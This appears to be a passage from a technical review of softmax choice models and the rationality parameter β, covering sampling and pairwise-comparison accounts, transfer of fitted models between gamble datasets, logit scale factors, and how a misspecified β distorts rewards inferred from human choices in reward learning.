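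If all payoffs and the target are ten times as high and β stays at 1, the person picks the best option more than 99.99% of the time. They need three proposals on average instead of two. Someone who averages outcomes would need a hundred times as many draws to keep β constant.

The search takes longer when good options are rare. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. By calculation, the search takes about 19 proposals at a β of 10 and yields an average utility of 0.89. Multiplying the utilities by ten at the same β raises the number of proposals to about 200, but averaging outcomes would require a much larger increase.

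β is so stable here because the person sees an option's value exactly as soon as it comes to mind. Chance affects only which options come up and whether the person accepts them. But β is also part of the acceptance rule. The person accepts an option €1 below the target e<sup>−β</sup> times as often as one at the target, whether the target is €6 or €6,000. Someone who instead judged each option as a percentage of the target would make the same choices after a tenfold increase in payoffs, and the fitted β would fall to a tenth.

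Ortega and colleagues justify the exponential with assumptions about the cost of search. They require that this cost depend only on the chance of hitting the target set, be higher for smaller chances, and add up over successive stages of narrowing down. Only a logarithm meets these requirements, so the cost of a decision is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of proposals. They define utility as the negative of this cost, up to a constant, which makes the acceptance probability exponential in utility. The argument does not imply that utility, defined this way, rises in proportion to money, so a person could have a constant β per unit of utility and a changing β per euro.

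The person must also be willing to reconsider rejected options. Someone who crosses them off would choose the three options 76%, 18% and 6% of the time, which gives a fitted β of 1.36. With a million options, crossing them off makes almost no difference, because the same one rarely comes up twice.

### Splitting an option into parts

Adding duplicates of an option can change the fitted β of someone who averages draws, but it has no effect under rejection sampling if the duplicates split the original's prior probability. Suppose the €5 option becomes two identical options that each come to mind a sixth of the time. A €5 option still comes up in a third of proposals, and the person accepts it with the same probability as before. The two together still get 24% of choices, and the search still takes two proposals on average.

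If all four options instead come to mind equally often, the two €5 options together are chosen 39% of the time, and the €6 option's share drops from 67% to 53%, as the ordinary softmax rule predicts. β is 1 in both cases, but a researcher who wrongly assumed equal priors in the first case would fit a different value. To predict the effect of duplicates, a researcher therefore has to know whether people think of them as one option or several.

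### Comparing options in pairs

Rejection sampling assumes that people recognize an option's value at once. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*, derive a softmax without this assumption. In their procedure, a person has t seconds to choose:

1. The person starts with an arbitrary option as the provisional choice.
2. Another option comes to mind as a challenger.
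3. The person gathers noisy evidence about the two until the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold B. That option is the new provisional choice.
4. The person repeats steps 2 and 3 until time runs out, then takes the provisional choice.

Each comparison follows the drift diffusion model, a standard model of decisions between two options. After τ seconds, the net evidence for option a over option b is

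$$Z(\tau)=[v(a)-v(b)]\,\tau+\sqrt{2}\,W(\tau)$$

where v is an option's value and W is a random walk in continuous time. The evidence tends to drift toward the better option, and it drifts faster when the difference in value is larger. The noise is the same for every pair. The probability that a wins is then

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-B[v(a)-v(b)]}}$$

This is the softmax rule for two options, with β equal to the threshold B.

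With more options, the provisional choice keeps changing, but the share of comparisons that each option enters as the provisional choice settles down. At that point, switches from a to b are as frequent as switches from b to a. If a challenges b as readily as b challenges a, the shares m must satisfy

$$\frac{m(a)}{m(b)}=\frac{P(a\text{ beats }b)}{P(b\text{ beats }a)}=e^{B[v(a)-v(b)]}$$

for every pair, and only a softmax with β = B does.

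Time is more likely to run out during a long comparison than a short one, which favors options that are hard to tell apart from their challengers. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume that challengers come to mind with a probability inversely proportional to how long the comparison should take, so that people give priority to quick and accurate comparisons. This assumption also removes the deadline's bias, because each option then remains the provisional choice for the same average time per challenger. If all challengers were equally likely, the calculated probabilities for €6, €5 and €4 with a threshold of 1 and a distant deadline would be 65%, 26% and 9%, close to but not equal to the softmax values.

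The result also requires that neither option has a head start, that the threshold is the same for all comparisons before a given deadline, and that the person has time for enough comparisons. People are known to lower their thresholds under time pressure. If a longer deadline raises the threshold, β rises with the time available even though the values stay the same.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues simulated choices among eight snacks to see how many comparisons are enough. They used thresholds derived from an earlier experiment, 0.849 for a 4-second deadline and 1.442 for a 12-second deadline. When the snacks' values were one unit apart, the simulated people made an average of 18 comparisons in 4 seconds and 32 in 12 seconds. The choice frequencies were indistinguishable from a softmax at both deadlines. The softmax probability of picking the best snack is 57% at the short deadline and 76%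 at the long one. The simulations show that the procedure is fast enough to be plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that it is still an open question whether people really choose by a series of pairwise comparisons.

They also allow for a head start. If the head start does not depend on the deadline and does not create systematic cycles in people's preferences, it multiplies each option's softmax weight by a fixed factor, which plays the same role as the prior Q in rejection sampling.

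*Algorithmic Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to almost any method of comparing two options, provided that a cycle of choices from a to b to c and back to a is as likely as the same cycle in reverse. As the number of comparisons grows, the choice probabilities approach a softmax. Some comparisons may be free of error, as when a person notices that one gamble dominates another. Options that lose such a comparison drop out, and the softmax applies to the rest.

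Averaging draws violates this condition. Suppose someone makes pairwise comparisons between a ticket that pays €10 half the time, a sure €4 and a sure €3, each time judging the ticket by the average of two draws. The probability that three comparisons take the person from the €4 to the ticket, then to the €3 and back to the €4 is 19%. The reverse cycle is impossible because the €3 never beats the €4. After many comparisons with equally likely challengers, the person would hold the ticket 60% of the time, the €4 31% and the €3 9%. The ticket is then 1.9 times as likely as the €4, compared with three times when the €3 is not available. Under a softmax rule, this ratio would be the same with or without the €3.

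### Puzzles under time pressure

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested whether a change in β can describe the effect of time pressure. They paid 30 online participants $10 each to solve logic problems presented as visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed six patches of patterned black and white circles. Participants had to choose black or white for each of three circles in the center, so that every patch had at least one circle of the same color in the same position. Only one of the eight possible answers solved each puzzle.

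The participants first practiced four puzzles for 90 trials of 10 seconds each. They then had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds in each of 285 test trials. They did not know the limit in advance, saw a warning one second before the end and could change their answer until then. The test also included a fifth puzzle that they had not practiced.

Ortega and Stocker fitted a softmax with a prior to each participant's answers. The values of the eight answers could differ between puzzles but had to stay the same across the three time limits, so only β could account for differences between time limits.

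The fitted β rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time available, so each doubling of time added about the same amount. If someone drew outcomes at a constant rate and averaged them, their β would grow with the square root of time, or by 41% per doubling. These two patterns are hard to tell apart with only three time limits that span a factor of four.

The fitted probabilities diverged from the observed ones by an average of 0.035 bits with the prior and 0.050 bits without it, a significantly worse fit. When people had little time, they tended to fall back on answers they gave often, such as the solution to the most frequent puzzle.

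Both errors are small, but Ortega and Stocker measured them on the same choices they used to fit the models, and the better model had an extra set of probabilities estimated from those choices. They also added one imaginary choice to each of the 120 combinations of puzzle, time limit and answer. With only 285 real choices per participant, this smooths the data considerably and probably makes both models look more accurate.

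The participants had probably learned to recognize the four practiced puzzles, and the extra time gave them a better chance of doing so. They did not learn to solve such puzzles in general, since they failed to solve the unpracticed puzzle even though it was the most frequent puzzle with the colors reversed.

The experiment supports a β that depends on time, but it does not test the pairwise-comparison procedure. In that procedure, people set their threshold to suit a known deadline, whereas Ortega and Stocker's participants did not know the deadline and so could not have set a different threshold for each time limit. β could still have risen because the shortest trials ended before participants had made enough comparisons, but the choice probabilities would then not be an exact softmax.

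### Noise that grows with the payoffs

Rejection sampling and pairwise comparison both keep β constant when the stakes change, because larger payoffs do not increase the noise. A sampler who averages outcomes is in a different position, since the noise is the spread of the payoffs themselves. The pairwise model can represent both cases. If the evidence has a variance of s² per second and the value gap is Δ, the probability of taking the better of two options is

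$$P(\text{better option})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2B\Delta/s^2}}$$

so β is 2B/s². The next table shows the calculated effect of multiplying all payoffs by ten, starting from a gap of €1 and a β of 1:

| | Picks better option | β (per euro) |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 73% | 1 |
| Tenfold payoffs, same noise, same threshold | over 99.99% | 1 |
| Tenfold payoffs, tenfold noise, tenfold threshold | 73% | 0.1 |
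| Tenfold payoffs, tenfold noise, same threshold | 52% | 0.01 |

In the last case, a person who stops sampling as soon as one option is ahead by a fixed number of euros chooses worse at higher stakes, because the payoffs are so large that one or two lucky draws can be enough to reach that lead.

An example in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, shows how easily noise can depend on payoffs. A person chooses among QR codes, each with 441 black or white squares, and earns €1 for every black square in the chosen code, but has time to look at only four random squares in each. Two of the codes have 248 and 229 black squares. By calculation, someone who takes the code with more black squares in the sample picks the better of these two 55% of the time, which gives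 a β of about 0.01 per euro. If every black square paid €10, the person would see the same squares and make the same choices, so β would fall to about 0.001 per euro.

This distinction explains much of the drift in the earlier cases. If the noise had been constant in size, choices should have changed much more when McKelvey and colleagues quadrupled payoffs. The students who drew outcomes should also have taken two gambles with the same value gap equally often.

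However, β can fall at higher stakes even if the noise has not grown. In the model of pairwise comparisons, v stands for the average activity of a group of neurons. If this activity rises less than in proportion to money, multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies the differences in v by less than ten. The β per euro then falls with the same noise and threshold.

### When β measures effort

In both procedures, β also measures how much effort goes into a choice. A higher β means more proposals under rejection sampling, or more evidence per comparison when people compare options in pairs. A researcher who finds a higher β at a longer deadline may therefore have measured a real change in deliberation with a correct model, since the softmax rule allows β to differ between deadlines.

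This reading can be tested, because Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, when no option has a head start, changing β cannot reverse which of two choices people get right more often. So if people choose more reliably between a and b than between c and d at a short deadline, they must also do so at a long one.

A person who averages draws can break this rule. Suppose more time means five draws instead of two. With two draws, the person chooses the €10 ticket over a sure €4 in 75% of choices, and an 80% chance of €4 over a sure €3 in 64%. With five draws, the rates are 66% and 74%, so the order of the two rates reverses. No pair of βs can reproduce this reversal, whatever values the researcher assigns to the options. Finding such reversals in real choices would be strong evidence against the view that time changes only effort.

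A negative β at a fixed deadline would also be hard to explain. When neither option has a head start, someone who makes no effort picks at random and has a β of zero, so too little effort cannot make a person choose the worse option more than half the time. If β is negative, either the values used to fit it are wrong or the person is choosing in some other way.

Researchers can also measure effort separately. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose estimating the threshold from choices between two options under different deadlines, then comparing it with the β fitted to choices from larger sets. If the threshold and β did not rise together as deadlines lengthened, β would be a poor measure of effort.

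The same approach could help explain a fall in β at higher stakes. An experimenter could keep the deadline constant, multiply the payoffs and estimate the threshold from people's choices and response times. If β fell because people made less effort, the threshold should fall too, and people should decide faster than they would from the larger value gaps alone. If β fell by the same factor that multiplied the payoffs, while choices and response times stayed the same, reduced effort would be unlikely to explain it. The noise, or the way people turn money into value, would have to depend on the payoffs.

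## Moving a fitted model from one set of gambles to another

A β fitted to one set of gambles can predict choices about another set worse than a coin toss would, even if the same person makes both sets of choices in the same way. The person in the earlier example draws five outcomes from a gamble and compares their average with a sure 3 points. Fitting β only to this person's choices about the gamble with the common prize (4 points with probability 0.8) gives 5.2 per point. The value gap is the same for the gamble with the rare prize (32 points with probability 0.1), so the softmax rule with this β predicts that the person will take it 74% of the time too, but the person takes it 41% of the time.

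A common measure of such errors is the log loss. For each choice, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person took, and its unit is the nat. For the rare prize, the average loss per choice is

$$-\bigl[0.410\,\ln 0.737+0.590\,\ln 0.263\bigr]\approx 0.91$$

A coin toss would score 0.69. The next table shows what happens if the researcher refits β to other data (all values are calculated):

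| Choices used to fit β | β (per point) | Predicted rate, both gambles | Loss, common prize | Loss, rare prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prize only | 5.2 | 74% | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Half of each | 1.5 | 57% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Rare prize only | −1.8 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| None (coin toss) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Refitting β to an even mix of choices reduces the loss for the rare prize to 0.73, which is still worse than a coin toss. Refitting it to the rare prize alone gives the lowest possible loss for that gamble, but then the model does badly on the common prize. No β can do well on both, because the softmax rule gives both gambles the same probability.

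The negative β also describes the person poorly. Offered a sure 4 points or a sure 3, someone who averages draws always takes the 4, but a softmax rule with a β of −1.8 predicts they will take it only 14% of the time. A researcher who rules out negative values will get a β of zero, which predicts they will take the 4 half the time.

### From the laboratory to online workers

In practice, a new dataset usually brings new people and a new setting as well as new gambles. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, moved models between three collections of choices in which people repeatedly picked one of two gambles:

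| Dataset | Participants | Problems | Choices per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC15 | 446 students at two Israeli universities | 150 | 25 |
| CPC18 | CPC15's students and others at the same universities | 270, including all of CPC15's | 25 |
| choices13k | 14,711 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | over 13,000 | 10 |

CPC15 and CPC18 come from competitions to predict human choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports that CPC18 includes demonstrations of 14 classic anomalies. The students in CPC15 earned 45 shekels on average. The online workers received $0.75 plus a bonus based on one randomly chosen trial.

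Thomas and colleagues tested models much more flexible than a softmax rule with a single β, so their results show whether the problem affects such models too. One of them, BEAST, is partly a sampling model. It adds the difference between the gambles' estimated expected values, the difference between the averages of a few simulated outcomes from each gamble, and a random error. Some of the simulated outcomes are deliberately biased, for example toward the worst case. The other models were a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a support vector machine and two neural network designs.

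CPC15 is too small to train a neural network from scratch, so Thomas and colleagues first trained one on BEAST's predictions for a large set of artificial problems, and then on the students' choices. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) had introduced this kind of pretraining, along with the choices13k dataset.

The next table gives each model's mean squared error, multiplied by 100, on held-out test data from each dataset. An error of 0.5 means predicted choice rates are typically off by about 7 percentage points, and an error of 2.8 means about 17 points.

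| Model | Trained on | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Random forest | CPC15 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Support vector machine | CPC15 | 1.65 | 2.47 | 2.24 |
| Larger network, pretrained | CPC15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Random forest | choices13k | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | choices13k | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| Larger network, pretrained | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
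| Larger network | choices13k | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |
| Smaller network, pretrained | choices13k | 1.83 | 1.95 | 1.34 |
| Smaller network | choices13k | 2.01 | 2.24 | 1.33 |

Every model did better on the dataset it was trained on than on the one from the other setting. A network trained on the thousands of online problems in choices13k predicted the students' choices much worse than a network trained on fewer than 150 laboratory problems.

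Thomas and colleagues looked for where the datasets differed by comparing the predictions of two networks on the problems in choices13k, one trained on CPC15 and the other on choices13k. The predictions differed most when one gamble was clearly better, with the network trained on choices13k predicting choice rates closer to 50%.

People's actual choices show the same shift toward 50/50 when one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff and a better chance of reaching some. In 95% of such problems in CPC15, the students chose the dominant gamble 84% to 100% of the time. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%.

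Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers chose more noisily. They tested this by adding noise to the network trained on CPC15. If P is the network's predicted choice rate, the new prediction is

$$P'=(1-g)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-f\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P}}}+\frac{g}{2}$$

A share g of the workers guess, and the rest choose with log odds f times the students'. In a softmax rule, multiplying the log odds by f is the same as multiplying β by f. g was estimated at 0.276 and f at 0.62. With these values, a choice rate of 60% in the laboratory would become 55% online, 90% would become 72%, and 99% would become 82%.

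The noise reduced the network's error on the choices13k test problems from 2.77 to 1.53. A network of the same design trained on choices13k had an error of 1.00 with pretraining and 1.30 without. Adding noise closed 70% of the gap to the pretrained network and 84% of the gap to the one without pretraining. On CPC15, where the extra noise does not belong, it raised the error from 0.53 to 1.43.

These figures make the noise model look somewhat better than it should, because Thomas and colleagues estimated f and g from choices13k. They had thus already fitted the model to thousands of online choices, though only to set two numbers. The random forest was trained only on CPC15 and had an error of 1.76 on choices13k. A random forest averages many trees, so it may have made fewer extreme predictions to begin with.

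### Noisier people or different problems

Thomas and colleagues conclude that choices13k contains more decision noise than the laboratory data, but the two datasets also use different problems. Bourgin and colleagues explain that the competition organizers deliberately included gambles that elicit every known deviation from expected utility, and sampled others from a much larger space. The choices13k problems were randomly selected from that space.

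When someone fits a softmax rule, a difference between problems can look exactly like a difference in noise. If people choose by averaging a few draws, payoffs with 1.6 times the spread would reduce β to about 0.62 of its previous value, even if people took the same number of draws.

Unlike a softmax rule based on expected values, the networks also receive the payoffs and probabilities, so they can learn that spread matters. But the network trained on CPC15 had few human choices to learn this from, and relied on BEAST for the rest. BEAST assumes less noise when one gamble dominates the other. If this assumption is too strong for many of the problems in choices13k, the network's predictions there would be too extreme, and online workers would look noisier than they are.

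Dominance can also be easy or hard to see. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, one gamble pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. The other pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. The first gamble dominates but is worth only $0.40 more on average, and many careful people could miss the dominance. A dataset with more problems of this kind would have choice rates closer to 50%.

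Chance explains some of the difference in ranges. choices13k works out to about 20 participants per problem, and CPC15 to about 90. Suppose each person in both datasets had a 90% chance of choosing the dominant gamble and made the same choice every time. Then 95% of the observed rates would lie between about 77% and 100% in choices13k, and between about 84% and 96% in CPC15. Chance therefore doesn't explain rates as low as 62%. It also can't explain why the models from CPC15 transferred so badly, because the models trained on choices13k had to predict the same noisy averages.

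CPC18 helps separate the two explanations, since its test problems were new but its participants came from the same universities as CPC15's. BEAST and the network pretrained on it predicted these new problems about as well as the ones in CPC15, with errors of 0.76 and 0.64, so new problems alone did not make their predictions much worse. On choices13k, their errors were 2.53 and 2.77.

By contrast, the other two models trained on CPC15 did about as well on new problems from a familiar laboratory (CPC18) as on new problems online (choices13k). The random forest's error was 1.62 on CPC18 and 1.76 on choices13k, and the support vector machine did slightly worse on CPC18 than on choices13k.

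We think the online choices probably were noisier, because the two models that best predicted choices on new laboratory problems predicted the online choices so badly. But the evidence is indirect. Thomas and colleagues could use only about 72% of the CPC18 test data, because the rest wasn't in the right format, and the problems they used may be more like CPC15's than the choices13k problems are.

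Even if the online choices were noisier, the cause need not be a difference between the workers and the students themselves. The workers had less practice with each problem and only one block of trials with feedback, while the students had four. The workers may also have sampled less. Under the normal approximation, people who take about 40% as many draws would have an f of 0.62.

The datasets contain only the share of participants who chose each gamble, so they cannot show whether a quarter of the workers guessed on every problem or everyone guessed some of the time. Individual workers' choices would help to distinguish the two. To separate the effect of the participants from the effect of the problems, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same gambles, number of trials and feedback. CPC15 and choices13k have no common set of gambles for this comparison.

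Plonsky and colleagues provide some evidence on which models transfer to new problems when the setting stays the same. They fitted several models to 182 problems from CPC18 and used them to predict choices without feedback in 48 others. BEAST's error was 1.00 on the scale used above, compared with 1.98 for a version of prospect theory with random choice. Decision by Sampling, in which people judge an amount by comparing it with others that come to mind, had an error of 4.34. So sampling alone doesn't make a model transfer well. BEAST had an advantage, though, because its parameters were also based on choices with feedback.

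### Economic models and flexible algorithms

Thomas and colleagues compared only a few datasets. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. Thirty of the groups came from a single study of risk preferences in different countries. The participants had stated their certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person considers as good as the lottery.

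Andrews and colleagues call each group a domain. They fit a model to one domain, use it to predict the certainty equivalents in another, and define the transfer error as the average loss of these predictions. If f is the prediction rule fitted to the training domain, and the target domain has m lotteries-and-answers pairs (x, y), their version in dollars is

$$e=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2}$$

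They divide this by the error of the same model when fitted to the target domain, and call the ratio transfer deterioration. A value of 1 means refitting the model would not reduce the error. The definition works with other measures of loss, so it also applies to the two gambles above. Using the β fitted to the common prize to predict choices about the rare one gives a log loss of 0.91, where refitting would give 0.68, so the deterioration is about 1.35.

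They compared two economic models with two general-purpose algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression. The economic models were expected utility, with one parameter for risk aversion, and prospect theory, with four parameters in its full version. When fitted and tested within the same domain, each algorithm predicted new answers better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 domains. The advantage was small. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times.

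Between domains, the economic models were more reliable. The next table shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile over all 1,892 pairs of a training domain and a different target domain:

| Model | Transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
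| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

If the domains are a random sample from a larger population, these ranges should contain the result for a new pair at least 86% of the time. The ranges overlap, and the random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs. But prospect theory rarely did much worse than the random forest, while the random forest's error was up to 33 times as large as prospect theory's.

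The algorithms' weakness was mostly with new lotteries rather than new people. Andrews and colleagues separated the two using the 30 countries, where participants had valued almost exactly the same lotteries. When they moved the models from one country to another, all the models had nearly the same transfer error. When they pooled the countries and moved the models from one lottery to another, the economic models' advantage was even larger than in the main comparison.

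They illustrate why with a model fitted to only one lottery, an even chance of $10 or nothing, which people value at $3. A decision tree can fit this by predicting $3 for every lottery, and expected utility can fit it with a suitable degree of risk aversion. If the next lottery pays $20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $10, the tree still predicts $3, but expected utility predicts close to $11.

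The results of Thomas and colleagues fit this pattern in one respect, since some theory helped there too. Pretraining on BEAST reduced the error of the larger network trained on choices13k from 1.94 to 1.38 when they moved it to CPC15.

However, Andrews and colleagues tested predictions of certainty equivalents, not of choices. Their models contain no β, and they did not measure how reliably people would choose between two lotteries. A theory of value could transfer well even if the β that turns its values into choice probabilities did not. Their study is evidence about how well models transfer in general, including the risk of applying them to new lotteries.

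### One scale factor for each dataset

Survey researchers have long had a remedy for datasets that differ in noise. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned marketing researchers that the scale of a logit model is inversely related to the variance of its errors, so noisier choices make all the fitted coefficients smaller.

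Suppose a survey about train tickets gives coefficients of −0.4 per euro and −0.1 per minute of travel, and a second survey gives −0.2 and −0.05. In both surveys, saving a minute is worth €0.25, so the respondents may have the same preferences and differ only in how noisy their choices are, even though the second survey's coefficients are half as large. A researcher can fit both surveys with one set of coefficients, multiplied by a scale factor of 0.5 for the second survey. If the second survey had instead given −0.2 and −0.1, saving a minute would be worth €0.50, and no single scale factor could account for the difference.

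The researcher can test this by comparing the model with shared coefficients and a scale factor to one that estimates every coefficient separately in each survey. With K coefficients, the first model has K − 1 fewer parameters, and if it fits significantly worse, the surveys differ in more than noise. When value is the expected payoff in money, K is 1, so the scale factor is just a second β and will fit the new dataset's average well whatever the reason for the drift.

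Multiplying β by a single scale factor is enough to move a fitted model to a second dataset if β changes by the same proportion for every problem. For people who sample with a fixed n, this happens when all payoffs in the second dataset are larger by the same factor. It also roughly happens when people take more draws per option in one dataset than in the other, as long as the averages of their draws are close to normally distributed.

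The noise that Thomas and colleagues added to their network doesn't quite meet this condition, because it combines the scale factor f with guessing, which doesn't change the log odds by the same factor in every problem. Together they multiply the log odds by a calculated 0.45 for a problem where the students choose one gamble 60% of the time, 0.42 where they choose it 90% of the time, and 0.33 where they choose it 99% of the time. A single factor would understate the noise in the easiest problems or overstate it in the hardest.

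A single scale factor can produce much larger errors when stakes vary within a dataset. The person in the earlier example draws five outcomes per option and picks the better one 79% of the time, both when the gap is €5 and when all payoffs are ten times as large. A dataset with only the low stakes gives a β of about 0.26 per euro, which correctly predicts 79% at those stakes. A dataset that mixes both stakes equally gives about 0.029, because the large gaps dominate the fit. The scale factor for the mixed dataset would be about 0.11, and the adjusted rule would predict that the person picks the better option 54% of the time at low stakes and 81% at high stakes, although the actual rate is 79% at both.

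*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents a model in which the scale can differ between people in the same dataset, and compares it with simpler models on ten datasets. Letting the scale differ between people helps if some choose more noisily than others, but not if one person's β differs between problems, as in the example with two stakes.

Researchers can also let the scale depend on features of each problem, as Zhu and colleagues did for games. For a sampler, the obvious feature is the spread of the payoffs. Dividing each value gap by that spread would remove the drift caused by higher stakes. It would not solve the rare-prize problem, because multiplying a β of 5.2 by a positive scale factor cannot give −1.8.

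## Inferring what people want from their choices

In the earlier cases, the researcher knew what each option was worth and used β to predict choices. In reward learning, a program instead fits a value function to people's choices, and an AI system then pursues whatever that function rates highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, the program learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Nobody knows the true values beforehand, so the program has to use an assumed β.

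### From choice rates to values

If a person picks one of two options with probability P, solving the softmax rule for the value gap gives

$$\hat{\Delta}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose a learner assumes a β of 5.2 per point, which is correct for the five-draw sampler's choices between a sure 3 points and the gamble with the common prize. The next table shows the gaps it would infer from this person's other choices (all values are calculated):

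| Gamble | Alternative | True gap | Takes gamble | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 3 | 0.2 | 74% | 0.2 |
| 40 with probability 0.8 | 30 | 2 | 74% | 0.2 |
| 32 with probability 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 41% | −0.07 |
| 100 with probability 0.1 | 3 | 7 | 41% | −0.07 |

For the two rare prizes, the inferred gap has the wrong sign, so an AI system acting on the person's behalf would turn down a gamble worth 7 points more than the alternative.

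More data would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose it starts with equal probability on two possible values for the prize of 32, one that makes the gamble worth 0.2 points more than the sure 3 and one that makes it worth 0.2 points less. After 100 typical choices, 41 for the gamble and 59 for the sure 3, it would favor the wrong value by more than 100 million to one.

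At ten times the stakes, the learner correctly infers which option is better but estimates the gap in value at a tenth of its true size. This matters when the system has to set priorities. If it can secure the better option either in one high-stakes choice, for a gain of 2 points, or in five low-stakes choices, for a total gain of 1 point, the learner estimates the gains at 0.2 and 1. The system would therefore pick the five low-stakes choices.

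A β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere does less damage. If a person follows a softmax rule with a β of 5.2 and the learner assumes 1, every inferred gap in value is 5.2 times too large. The ratios between the gaps stay the same, so a system that maximizes expected value makes the same decisions as it would with the correct β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner that assumes the wrong β still ranks all possible ways of acting in the right order. The theorem covers a person whose β is the same in every situation, but the sampler's β varies.

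The common scale of the inferred values matters if the system weighs them against something else. Chatbot training, for example, usually penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, and multiplying all the values by 5.2 makes that penalty relatively weaker.

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the guaranteed tolerance for a wrong β also does not extend to a learner's errors about how much people discount later rewards or how likely different outcomes are. A sampler who misses a rare prize acts much like someone with mistaken beliefs about probabilities.

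### Biased choosers treated as softmax choosers

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a learner loses by treating other kinds of choosers as softmax choosers. They simulated the choosers because nobody knows a real person's true values. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some were too optimistic, and others cared only about the best moment of an experience. In one set of tests, the choosers acted in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions.

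The learner saw up to 30 of a person's actions and assigned a probability to each of 64 reward functions. Chan and colleagues scored it by its log loss on the true reward function. A learner that starts with all 64 equally likely and ignores the actions scores 4.2 nats. A learner that assumed a softmax rule with a β of 10 could do worse than that.

In one example, a shortsighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they do not see a larger one farther away. The softmax learner assumes that the person considered both, and infers that they value the small reward almost as much as the large one.

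The learner did much better with the right model of the bias than with the softmax rule. It often still did better when it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It even did better when it modeled a short planning horizon as steep discounting, or the reverse.

With the right model, a biased person's choices can reveal more about what they want than a perfect decision-maker's. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, close to the 1.386 it would get by guessing. The behavior of drivers who planned only three steps ahead depended more on the rewards, and the learner's log loss for them was 0.690.

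None of the simulated people sampled outcomes. The closest type had an "illusion of control", which Chan and colleagues modeled by raising each probability to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2, a 10% chance counts as about 1%. Such a person underweights a rare outcome by the same amount every time, whereas a sampler overlooks it in some choices and overweights it in others.

### Measuring β before using it

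Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proposed estimating the rationality coefficient β separately for each type of feedback. Researchers had often set β to 1 for every type, even though comparing two routes may be much easier than steering a robot along a good one. Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward function to pursue, fitted β to their choices, and then used that β to infer unknown rewards.

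In simulations on a grid, the learner fitted β to 20 answers about known rewards and then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. When the simulated people were very noisy, fitting β worked much better than assuming a β of 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because it led the learner to draw overconfident conclusions from people's mistakes. In the example with 41 choices for the gamble and 59 against, a β of 1 would reduce the odds in favor of the wrong possibility to about 37 to one.

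This is compatible with the rescaling theorem, which concerns what a learner can infer with unlimited data. Ghosal and colleagues' learner chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions using only five answers, so β also determined how much weight it gave each answer.

They then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with shortsighted people and with those who cared only about the best moment, but not with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. For optimists, the fitted β also varied more from one reward function to another, so a β measured on known rewards was a poor guide to the unknown ones. This is the same problem as drift. Even a stable β did not guarantee success. For extremely shortsighted people, β hardly varied and the softmax rule described the behavior well, but the learner still could not identify the true reward because many other rewards fitted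 equally well.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations used deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The study is too small to show how much β varies between tasks.

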